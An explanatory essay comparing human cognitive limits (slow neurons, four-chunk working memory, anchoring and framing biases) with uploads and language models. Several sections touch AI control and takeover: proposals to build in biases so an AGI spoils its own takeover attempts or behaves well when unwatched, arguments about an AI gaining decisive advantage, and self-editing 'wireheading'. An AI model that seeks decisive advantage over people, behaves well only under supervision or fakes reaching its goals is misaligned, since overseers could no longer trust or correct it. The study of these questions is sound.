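# Human cognitive limits compared with digital minds: slow neurons, small working memory and biased judgement

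## Human limits, digital minds and what is being compared

Human thinking has measurable limits. Nerve cells signal slowly compared with electronic circuits, people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, and their judgements go wrong in predictable directions. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer, so it has no nerve cells. It is not obvious whether it would therefore escape these limits, or how much it would gain if it did. Some writers treat the limits as defects, some think they produce good strategies, and others hold that tools, knowledge and the outside world matter more.

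### Nerve cells, memory and shortcuts

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals with a brief electrical pulse called an action potential. Oregon State University's anatomy textbook chapter *12.5 The Action Potential* describes the sequence. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. A stimulus makes the inside less negative, and if the voltage reaches a threshold of −55 millivolts, channels in the cell membrane open and positively charged sodium rushes in, driving the voltage up to about +30 millivolts. Potassium then flows out and the voltage falls again. The whole process takes around 2 milliseconds, and the cell cannot start a second pulse while the first is under way. A stronger stimulus produces more pulses in quick succession, all the same size, and a stimulus below the threshold produces none.

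The pulse begins at the near end of the axon, the fibre that carries the cell's output. Sodium entering at one point spreads along the inside of the fibre and opens the channels a little further on. A bare axon regenerates the pulse at every point, which is slow. Other axons have an insulating wrapper, myelin, with gaps at intervals, and regenerate the pulse only at the gaps. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Increased Conduction Velocity as a Result of Myelination*, give speeds of roughly 0.5 to 10 metres per second without myelin and up to 150 with it. At 1 metre per second, a signal takes a tenth of a second to travel ten centimetres. At the far end, the pulse typically releases a chemical that acts on the next cell, where the process can start again. Electronic circuits transmit and relay signals far faster, though a brain has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel.

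Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once, such as the digits of a sum while carrying the one. Without rehearsal, its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The usual estimate of its size has fallen from about seven chunks to about four. A chunk is a group of items that memory treats as one unit, and what counts as a chunk depends on what the person already knows. For example, the letters AWOLNASAMIA are eleven items, but only three to someone who knows the acronyms AWOL, NASA and MIA (Gilchrist, 2015, *How should we measure chunks?*). *What's in a Name?* (Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane, 2016) recodes the sixteen binary digits 0000011110010011 as the decimal number 1939, and then as the start of the Second World War.

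Gobet and colleagues distinguish this deliberate recoding from an automatic kind, which psychologists think experts such as chess players acquire as they grow familiar with a field. Either way, a limit of four chunks doesn't set a fixed limit on how much information a person can hold, because chunks vary in size. This makes any direct comparison with computer memory awkward.

People also judge by heuristics, shortcuts that ignore part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, introduce the idea with an example from eyesight. Distant objects usually look less sharp than near ones, so people use sharpness as a clue to distance. The clue is decent, but people tend to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is very clear. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of this kind from a stated standard,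 such as logic, probability theory or accuracy. The standard has to be stated because a judgement can meet one standard and fail another. For example, two answers can be logically consistent with each other but both inaccurate.

One well-known bias is anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* gives an example most people have probably experienced, which is judging what a house is worth after seeing the asking price. An asking price carries some information about the house, but Tversky and Kahneman tested anchoring with a number that had no bearing on the answer. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group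 that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

In a second demonstration from the same paper, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those shown 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those shown the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting upwards too little. A mind that could finish the multiplication in five seconds would not need the partial result, but it is much less clear that faster arithmetic would help with the wheel of fortune.

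Framing is a change in choice that follows a change in description alone. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a debate over shops that charge more for paying by credit card. The card industry wanted the difference called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge", because customers mind a surcharge more than they mind missing a discount, although the prices are the same either way. In the paper's best-known experiment, 72 percent of one group preferred a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. A second group read that 400 of the 600 would die for certain, which is the same outcome, and only 22 percent chose it. Neither choice is wrong by itself, but it is inconsistent for the preference to change with the wording.

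### Two kinds of digital mind

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, distinguishes two kinds of digital mind. An upload is a hypothetical mind made by copying a particular human brain into software. The other kind is a system that engineers build from scratch, which may have little or no resemblance to human psychology. A faithful upload would start out with its original's habits of thought. Even if it ran on very fast hardware from the first day, it might still give too much weight to a house's asking price when judging its value. Sotala suggests that an upload might try to edit out its biases, while a built system might never have them. Editing could prove hard, especially if uploading arrives before anyone fully understands the brain.

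Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that biological minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, so assumptions about human nature need not hold for digital ones. Some may still hold, because a system that engineers build from scratch can pick up human habits when it is trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built this way. The comparison here concerns how well people and software do the same work, so it does not depend on whether these systems count as minds.

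### How a language model works

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. It handles text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, a computer runs the tokens so far through the model's layers in order and gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) expresses the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

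In the standard design each new token takes exactly one pass through the layers, as *DyLLM* (2026) explains, and a pass cannot begin until the previous token exists. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand passes in strict order. (Reading is different. The tokens of a question are all there at the start, so the hardware can process them together.)

Researchers have found ways to make language models generate text less sequentially. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, trains models to mark which parts of an answer are independent of each other so that they can be generated at the same time. Diffusion language models start with a text full of blanks and fill in many at once, but according to Jin, they have difficulty matching the quality of the standard method unless they take many steps.

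The context window is the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, including the question, any accompanying documents and whatever the model has produced so far. Comparing its size directly with that of human working memory is misleading, because the window is measured in tokens and working memory in chunks, and because a model doesn't necessarily use all the text in its window well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He thought digital minds could well have larger working memories than people, but that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM would mislead.

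Many models also write reasoning tokens, intermediate text that comes before the answer. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes two phases, in which the model generates reasoning from the question, then an answer from the question and the reasoning. The first phase can run to thousands of tokens, far longer than the answer. This helps because a single pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of steps. More tokens add more passes and leave a record that later passes can use, much as a person doing long multiplication writes down partial results. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists the drawbacks: the reasoning uses up context and time, it may be mistaken, and later computation may not use it.

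### Serial speed and throughput

"Faster" can mean two things. Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that must come one after another. Throughput is how much it processes per second, including work it does in parallel. Suppose a clerk can check one page a minute. A hundred clerks can check a hundred unrelated pages in a minute, so their throughput is a hundred times that of one clerk. But if each page gives the location of the next, as in a treasure hunt, the hundred clerks need a hundred minutes, the same as one clerk.

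Language models show the same split between total throughput and the speed of sequential work. If a computing centre serves a thousand users at once and produces 50 tokens a second for each, its throughput is 50,000 tokens a second, but a user whose problem needs 5,000 reasoning tokens in sequence still waits 100 seconds. A brain's individual steps are slow, but its throughput is very high because so many neurons work at once.

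Most real tasks mix parallel and serial work. Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, gives the speedup from adding processors. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. With f at 90 percent, ten processors give a speedup of about 5.3 and a thousand give about 9.9. The speedup never reaches 10, however many processors are added, because the remaining tenth of the work has to go step by step. Sotala adds a qualification from the computer scientist John Gustafson that in practice people often use extra processors to take on a larger problem, not to finish the old one sooner. More parallel power might then give a digital mind something like a bigger working memory, with more lines of thought open at once and more considerations in each decision.

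### Advantages that are not the absence of a limit

Discussions of digital minds often mix several kinds of advantage. A person takes two or three decades to grow up before doing productive work, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind quickly. Sotala lists copying, perfect co-operation between copies, better communication and the transfer of skills as "co-operative advantages", and treats biased reasoning separately under "human handicaps". Bostrom's list, as given by AI Impacts, likewise separates speed and storage from duplicability, goal coordination and memory sharing.

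An unedited upload running at ordinary human speed would have the same working memory and biases as the original person, and so would each of its copies. Ten thousand copies might still be formidable because of their number, but an employer with ten thousand staff already has some of the same advantage. Sotala notes that human organisations can add parallel power by adding members, though not serial speed. So if a thousand copies of a model finish a pile of work in an afternoon, the result is weak evidence about human limits unless the comparison also accounts for the number of workers.

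The remaining advantage comes from lacking a particular human limit, and its size depends on three things. The first is whether a digital mind would lack the limit at all. This can differ between an upload and a built system, and from one limit to the next within a single mind. An upload on fast hardware, for example, would no longer have slow neurons but would keep its biases. The second is whether the limit returns in another form. A language model has no axons, but it must produce its tokens in order, and it has no four-chunk store, but its context window is finite. The third is how much the limit changes results when people and machines do the same work. A small working memory hardly matters to somebody adding up a column of figures with a pencil, but it matters a great deal when the same person tries to follow a spoken argument with seven conditions.

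## The view that human limits are defects a digital mind would lack

The case for this view starts with evolution. *Plenty of room above us* attributes the human level of intelligence to accidents such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal, and *Human level is not the limit* describes humans as just the first generally intelligent system that worked. A mind built from computer hardware would not have these biological constraints. If they are the source of human limits, such a mind need not share those limits and should think better without them.

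### Errors of reasoning

Sotala uses the term "human handicaps" for errors of reasoning, which he sorts by cause. Some come from limited computation or from false assumptions. For example, people faced with a hard question tend to substitute the answer to an easier one. Someone estimating how much a company will grow over the next five years may just use its growth rate so far. This often works, but it ignores anything that might stop the growth. People can think about such things explicitly, but they don't do it automatically. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could edit the shortcut, or check the quick answer before accepting it.

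More hardware might fix a shortage of computation, but it would not correct a false assumption. If an assumption suited the world in which humans evolved but fails in the modern one, somebody has to rewrite it, however fast the mind runs.

People also tend to treat every mind as if it were human, including God and artificial intelligence, even when told not to. Sotala suggests that predicting other people mattered so much for survival that humans evolved specialised mental machinery for it, which leads them to apply human assumptions to any mind. He thinks digital minds could also misjudge others. An upload that had altered itself might misjudge unaltered people, and a built system might start without a good model of people. Still, biological humans could fall behind if digital minds changed faster than people could learn to predict them.

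Other false beliefs may persist because they are socially useful. For example, people who overrate their chances of success may attract allies more easily. More seriously, people may reason mainly to justify their first emotional reaction rather than to test it. If that bias is strong enough, Sotala argues, a mind without it could be "immensely more effective" at reaching correct theories. How strong it is remains an empirical question.

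On this view, a bias is part of a particular mental procedure, and a mind with access to its own procedures can change them. An upload might alter its simulated neurons to imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery. It could try changes on thousands or even millions of copies of itself, test each copy over a long period and delete any that got worse. A mind that was built rather than uploaded might need none of this, because its designers would have no reason to include the biases, though this is less certain for language models trained on human writing.

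A mind that can edit itself to remove biases can also add new ones. One danger is what Sotala calls wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. An upload distressed by the deaths of its friends might give itself the delusion that they were still alive, and might then not want to undo the change.

### Slow parts, small memory and fatigue

Bostrom argued in 2014, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints, that slow neurons limit the kinds of computation the brain can do well, as well as how fast it thinks. Neurons are so slow that anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain therefore has to rely on working in parallel, which suits pattern matching, such as recognising a face, but not long division, where each step needs the remainder from the step before.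 Many of the most useful algorithms in computer science also depend on steps done in sequence. Bostrom thinks a mind that combined the brain's parallel processing with fast sequential processing could do many tasks far more efficiently.

Slow signals also limit how big a brain can be while still working as one unit. At 120 metres per second, a signal can travel out and back in 10 milliseconds only if the two ends are no more than 60 centimetres apart. An electronic system with signals moving at the speed of light could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet the same time limit.

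Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a digital mind grasp intuitively some relationships that people can only work out step by step. People see at a glance which of two lines is longer, but have to reason through how five economic variables affect each other. A mind that could hold all five at once might see those effects just as easily. This conjecture assumes that the difficulty comes from the number of variables, not from working out how they interact.

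Bostrom also argues that seeing feels effortless, despite taking a massive amount of computation, because the brain has dedicated circuits for it. Humans have no such circuits for engineering, programming or business strategy, so they have to use what he calls "clunky general-purpose cognition". A digital mind might have dedicated support for these tasks too.

Neurons are less reliable than transistors, so a brain must use several elements to encode a single bit of information. More precise parts might avoid some of that duplication. Brains also tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, but microprocessors do neither.

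A faithful upload could still tire, even on a processor that never does, because it would reproduce the neural effects of fatigue. Sotala describes two remedies proposed by Carl Shulman. One is to save a copy of the upload while it is rested and motivated, and to replace the working copy with the saved one whenever it begins to tire. The other is to edit the effects of boredom and fatigue out of the brain state. Restarting from a saved copy is simpler, but the new copy would lack anything its predecessor had learned since the save unless somebody passed it on. That loss would matter much more to a scientist halfway through a proof than to a clerk processing unrelated forms. A digital mind built from scratch, rather than copied from a brain, might not need boredom at all.

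Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the case in terms of physics in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people (a figure that other writers dispute), never sleep or eat, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. These minds would also think better. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being far superior in only one or two respects, and they compare it to the Spanish conquistadors, who gained a great deal from relatively small advantages in technology and planning.

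An argument from physics shows what is possible, but not how hard it would be to build. The example of the conquistadors also fits poorly with the view that the brain's limits are what matter, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out, such conquests happened without significant differences in brain size or architecture.

### Whether biases shrink as intelligence rises

If biases come from limited computation, people with more mental capacity should be less biased. Citing 1998 work by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, Sotala claims that more intelligent people are less prone to some major biases, such as overconfidence and hindsight bias (the feeling, once the outcome is known, that it was predictable all along). He infers that computational limits cause at least some of the flaws in human reasoning.

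Stanovich and West compared university students' performance on reasoning tasks with their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. One task was to judge whether a plainly false conclusion follows logically, as in "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." Scores on this task had a correlation of 0.47 with SAT scores in one experiment and 0.41 in another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.17 for outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out, and 0.55 for a combined score over seven tasks. But when Stanovich and West asked students how sure they were of their answers to factual questions, they found a negligible correlation between SAT scores and overconfidence, one of Sotala's two examples.

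Stanovich and West went further in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008). In seven studies, many classic biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, framing, outcome bias and the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because of what has already been invested in it), according to the abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009). In a further experiment, ability did help people avoid other errors, such as denominator neglect, in which someone prefers 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is the bigger number.

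In one of the 2008 experiments, participants read that a car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Of those told it was a German car on American roads, 78 percent wanted it banned, compared with 51 percent of those told it was a Ford Explorer on German roads. Each participant saw one version, so nothing prompted them to notice the double standard. Those above the median in intelligence showed it as much as those below.

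The samples may understate the relationship, because a narrow range of ability makes correlations look weaker. A passage from the research, quoted in the comments on lukeprog's *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations* (2011), puts the students' average SAT score about 0.6 standard deviations above the national mean, with a spread only 55 to 70 percent as wide as the national one. If the spread were 60 percent as wide, the standard correction would raise a correlation of 0.10 to about 0.17 but leave a correlation of zero unchanged. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlations for probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Even at 0.35, intelligence accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation between people. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021)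 treats it as an open question whether the two are distinct at all.

A missing correlation does not rule out a computational cause, because if every human brain were far too small for some task, clever and less clever people would all fail at it. But on the 1998 tasks, some students of modest ability gave the correct answers, so those answers can't have needed exceptional capacity. Marginal Revolution notes that people with higher IQs are more likely to reason rationally when they know that rationality is at issue, and less so otherwise. For many biases, people seem to have enough capacity but don't notice that they should use it. More speed or memory wouldn't necessarily help a digital mind notice. Sotala's idea of rewriting the shortcuts is more promising here than his appeal to greater computing power, since a rewritten shortcut could include the check that people leave out.

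### What the view depends on

Sotala says most of the advantages he lists depend on hardware continuing to improve, on minds being easy to understand and modify, or on both. Overcoming biases requires both, while thinking faster requires only better hardware. Replacing a tired upload with a rested one also requires only better hardware, because people can restart a saved copy of a brain without understanding how it works.

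The hardware requirement for an upload is very uncertain. Sotala cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that running one in real time would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations per second, a ten-million-fold range. A built system could need much less, since its designers don't have to imitate biology.

It is just as unclear how easy minds are to modify. Richard Loosemore has argued that a mind's overall behaviour may not be derivable from the behaviour of its interacting parts. If so, improving a mind would require systematic trial and error, which is slower but still possible. Sotala also asks whether general intelligence rests on a compact theory or on a collection of special tricks. If it rests on a collection of tricks, removing one bias might not help to remove another.

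The legal philosopher John Danaher examined Sotala's argument in 2013 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls the claim that AI would have decisive advantages over people the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", and asks which other arguments depend on it. One is I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Another is the argument that a powerful AI with goals opposed to human ones would probably bring doom. Danaher says such an AI would be no more worrying than an unfriendly person if it had only ordinary human abilities.

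Danaher finds the case for the thesis "reasonably powerful" but incomplete, because the advantages also have to be of the right kind. A machine that never tired would get through more work, for example, but it couldn't necessarily design a smarter successor. He also wonders whether copies of an AI would co-operate as perfectly as Sotala suggests, since self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine. He bases his verdict on hardware, self-improvement and co-operation and leaves out the avoidance of human biases, so the weak link between bias and intelligence does not affect it.

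### Putting the limits back in

If human limits hold a mind back, engineers could impose them on an AI to keep it controllable, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). The AI would have at most 10 gigabytes of storage, too little for the compressed text of English Wikipedia, which then took up about 12. Its short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory. Like a person, it would take longer to decide when it had more options, and each doubling of the number of equally likely options would add the same delay.

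Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also give the AI selected biases. The planning fallacy, a tendency to be too optimistic about plans, would spoil any attempt at a takeover. The spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how many others are watching them, would encourage the AI to behave well without supervision. Some of these choices could backfire. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want confirmation bias to keep the AI convinced that helping humans is useful, but an AI that began with the opposite belief would hold that belief just as firmly. They warn that engineers should add biases with caution.

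Trazzi and Yampolskiy don't think limiting the hardware would be enough. The brain's algorithms may not be the best available, so a better-designed mind might achieve more with the same number of operations. They also concede that it may be impossible to build a generally intelligent AI under such heavy constraints. People are generally intelligent despite slow neurons, a working memory of about four chunks and many biases, which suggests that the brain uses its resources rather well.

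## The view that human limits produce good strategies

Some of the brain's apparent faults may be sensible ways of coping with slow neurons and a small working memory. This idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who criticised the "economic man" of economic theory, who always finds the best option, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted a standard of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have, in the environments where they live. He called this bounded rationality, a term that now covers many different accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

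Simon used chess as an example. Finding the best move would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations, as Lieder (2017) recounts in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. A machine that checked 10³⁰ of them every second would still need 10⁹⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. So a digital mind would have limits too, though much wider than human ones.

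Simon thought people deal with such problems by "satisficing", which means settling for something good enough. Someone looking for a house, for example, might decide what they need and take the first one that meets those needs. Some later researchers who built on this idea argue that simple rules can beat complicated ones even when thinking takes no time or effort, while others treat errors as a trade-off for saving time. The two arguments have different implications for a digital mind.

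### When ignoring information improves accuracy

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that more information and computation often don't give better answers, even when they take no extra time or effort. One of their main examples is take-the-best, a heuristic for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. A person using it checks the available clues in order of how reliable each has been, stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities, and ignores the rest. If that clue is that only one city has a football team in the top league, the person guesses that this city is bigger.

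Gigerenzer and Brighton compare take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that calculates a weight for every clue. Across 20 data sets, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the data used to build the model more closely, but take-the-best predicted new cases better. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

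The explanation comes from a standard result in statistics:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in psychology. If a rule learns from many different samples of the same size, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is randomness that no rule can predict. A flexible rule can fit almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but it also fits chance patterns in its sample, which raises its variance.

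Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Leaving out noise, which is the same for every rule, its expected error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 4 + 1 = 5. A flexible rule with no bias and a variance of 9 has an expected error of 9, so the simple rule predicts better. But variance usually shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. With twice the data, the two rules tie at about 4.5. With ten times the data, the flexible rule's error falls to about 0.9, while the simple rule's falls only to about 4.1 because more data doesn't reduce its bias.

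Which rule works best also depends on the environment, a relationship whose study Gigerenzer and Brighton call ecological rationality. They tested take-the-best against a more laborious version that works out how reliable each clue is given the clues already used. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment and worse in another, where the clues were unrelated. In both cases, nearly all the difference came from variance.

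Speed alone might therefore not help a digital mind. A faster mind that applied the flexible rule to the same small sample would make the same poor prediction sooner. More data would help, and a mind that could read far more than a person, or pool the experience of its copies, might often have enough for the flexible rule to predict better. It could also use spare computation to test both rules on data it had held back, and keep the more accurate one.

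These comparisons show how well take-the-best would work if people used it, but not whether they do. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people rely on such heuristics. The formula also doesn't justify every human bias. When a wheel of fortune pulls people's estimates towards a random number, the estimates vary with the wheel. This kind of anchoring adds variance, so it needs a different defence.

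### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, present it as a way to understand human cognition in general. On this account, a person should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in the answer is worth more than the time it takes. Some error will then usually remain, because removing it would take more time than the improvement is worth.

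Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman applied this to anchoring in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (2012). In their model, the mind uses a standard algorithm called Metropolis-Hastings. It starts at the anchor and considers small random changes to its estimate one at a time, always accepting those that make the estimate more plausible and sometimes accepting those that make it less plausible. Enough steps would remove the anchor's influence entirely, but the first few remove most of the error, so it can make sense to stop early.

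A simplified version shows how early. Let d be the starting error, and suppose each step leaves a fraction r of the error that was there before. After t steps the error is d·rᵗ. If each step costs c, in the same units as the error, the total cost is

d·rᵗ + c·t

Another step is worth taking as long as it removes more than c of error. Setting the derivative to zero gives d·rᵗ·ln(1/r) = c, so at the best stopping point the remaining error is

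c / ln(1/r)

A worse anchor calls for more steps of adjustment but leaves the same error at the end, unless each step takes so much time or effort that it is best not to adjust at all. Harder problems, where each step removes less of the error, leave more bias.

For example, an error might start at 100 and halve with every step. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the best plan is to stop after about six steps, with an error of about 1.4. If the penalty is 0.01, the best plan is to stop after about thirteen steps, with an error of about 0.014. A mind with a penalty per step 100 times smaller should therefore end up with one hundredth of the bias after only about seven extra steps.

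This prediction depends on the mind taking more steps before it stops. An upload that kept its original's habit of stopping after six steps would reach the same biased estimate sooner. Taking an extra step must also have less of a downside than before, which might not be true if the upload's competitors had sped up as well and every second now mattered more.

The model also assumes that people's knowledge is right on average. If someone has badly mistaken beliefs about Mars, further adjustment moves their estimate closer to those beliefs, not to the truth. The model by itself doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder suggests that people are used to conversations in which a number in a question is a hint about the answer. That habit is reasonable with a helpful speaker, but it leads to errors when the number comes from a wheel.

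### How well the anchoring model fits people

Lieder and colleagues first tested the model on an existing experiment in which 54 people estimated six quantities. One was how long Mars takes to orbit the sun, which people tend to estimate by starting from the Earth's 365 days. The model's predictions of how far people would adjust had a correlation of 0.95 with their actual adjustments. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but there were only six questions, and the researchers had set that number using the same answers. In a second experiment, some people had to remember a string of eight letters while they made their estimates. They showed more anchoring, and the model fitted their answers best with a higher penalty per step (0.31, against 0.18 for people with nothing to remember).

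A more direct test is to change the penalties for time and error and see whether people respond. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. Participants lost points for every second they took in some rounds, and for every minute of error in some. The first experiment let people find their own starting point, or anchor. The second gave them one by asking whether the bus would leave before or after a certain time. The table shows how far people moved from the anchor toward the correct answer, on average, as a share of the full distance.

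| Costs | People's own anchor | Anchor given to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted more when errors were penalized and less when taking time was penalized. Whether they adjusted by the right amount is less clear. When errors were penalized but there was no penalty for taking time, the model implies almost no remaining bias, yet people covered only 58 percent of the distance in one experiment and 44 percent in the other.

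Some of this shortfall may have innocent causes. Even when the game had no penalty for taking time, participants may sensibly have wanted to finish, since a perfect prediction in the first experiment earned only one cent. The departure times were also partly random, so even an ideal forecaster's predictions would vary less than the actual departures, and this way of measuring adjustment would count the difference as anchoring. The comparison between conditions is therefore more informative than the percentages. Because the experiments used only two levels of each cost, they also can't show whether people fine-tune their effort or switch between a quick mode and a careful one.

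Other research on anchoring fits the model less well. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard test, and others that found anchoring even when the anchor appeared too briefly for people to notice it. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that people who have just been woken at night don't anchor more, although they should if adjusting takes effort.

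If anchoring comes from a shortage of computation, more intelligent people should anchor less, but Stanovich and West found no such correlation. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, also found only a weak link overall, but a substantial one among more reflective participants. Perhaps extra capacity reduces anchoring only in people who are inclined to use it. Early stopping probably explains part of anchoring, particularly when people choose their own starting point, but probably not all of it.

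### Limited time, computation and communication

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, extends the argument from single biases to human intelligence as a whole. He thinks three limits explain much of what is distinctive about it: people have only one lifetime to learn in, they have only one brain to compute with, and they can't copy the contents of that brain into another.

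The shortage of time explains why people learn from so few examples. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn, and even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. By contrast, the language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking continuously would need more than 5,000 years to produce that much text. A learner with as little data as a person has to start with good assumptions about what the world is like, which Griffiths thinks evolution partly supplies. For the same reason, a simple rule can beat a flexible one on a small sample.

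Griffiths argues that people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in at most 20 moves, using what he describes as a gigantic lookup table of shortest paths. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side first. These methods take more moves, but they fit in a small booklet. A mind with enough computation could plan all the way to the end and wouldn't need subgoals. Griffiths suggests this is why Go experts have found some AI moves alien. The programs choose moves for a small expected advantage many steps later, so people who look for a nearer goal don't find one.

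The third limit, on communication, explains teaching, language and culture. When people die, whatever they have learned and not passed on is lost, so people developed writing, schools and scientific journals. If one AI system can copy what it has learned directly into another, it may not need any of these.

Language models share only some of these human limits. They have vastly more data than a person, but their computation per token is limited, and reasoning tokens help them work around that. Griffiths's account of subgoals would predict this, although the models may simply have learned to work this way from human writing. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people when they face the same limits, and gives the example of a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow radio link to Earth.

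### Whether a small memory is an advantage

Some researchers go beyond the claim that people make good use of limited resources and argue that a limit can itself be useful. In the early 1990s the psychologist Elissa Newport and the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman proposed that children learn language well partly because their memories are small. A child who can take in only a few words at a time has to learn the small pieces first. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite this work as a case where less memory and simpler input speed up learning.

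Elman's evidence came from a small neural network, which learned complicated sentences only if it began with simple ones or with a short memory that gradually grew. However, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks learned at least as well when they were trained on complicated sentences from the beginning. Their result removes much of the reason to think that a digital mind would benefit from starting with a small memory, though it doesn't settle how children learn.

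The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa has made a related proposal about human evolution, the cognitive trade-off hypothesis. It holds that humans' small working memory may have pushed them to develop language and other tools for combining ideas. The AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer describes the hypothesis in an interview, Eppe and Oudeyer's *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021). In Matsuzawa's best-known test, numbers appear briefly at scattered places on a screen before blank squares replace them, and the subject must touch the squares in the order of the numbers. Chimpanzees can be very good at this, and Oudeyer says that people can't do it at all.

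The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it sounds, because the animals had practised a great deal. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people who practised the task could match the accuracy of Matsuzawa's best-performing chimpanzee. The task also tests brief memory for where numbers were, while the limit that matters for most human work is how well people can reason about several things at once. Oudeyer himself presents the idea as an intuition that is "still not very precise".

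Even if the hypothesis is right about the past, a small memory may not be useful now. A species might have needed a tight memory limit to invent language, but a digital mind can learn language from people who already have it.

### The case for biased AI

If human shortcuts work well, engineers might want to copy them. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, argue for building versions of human cognitive biases into machine learning systems. They expect this to help where data is scarce and the future may not resemble the past, but not in chess or Go, where the rules stay the same and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs.

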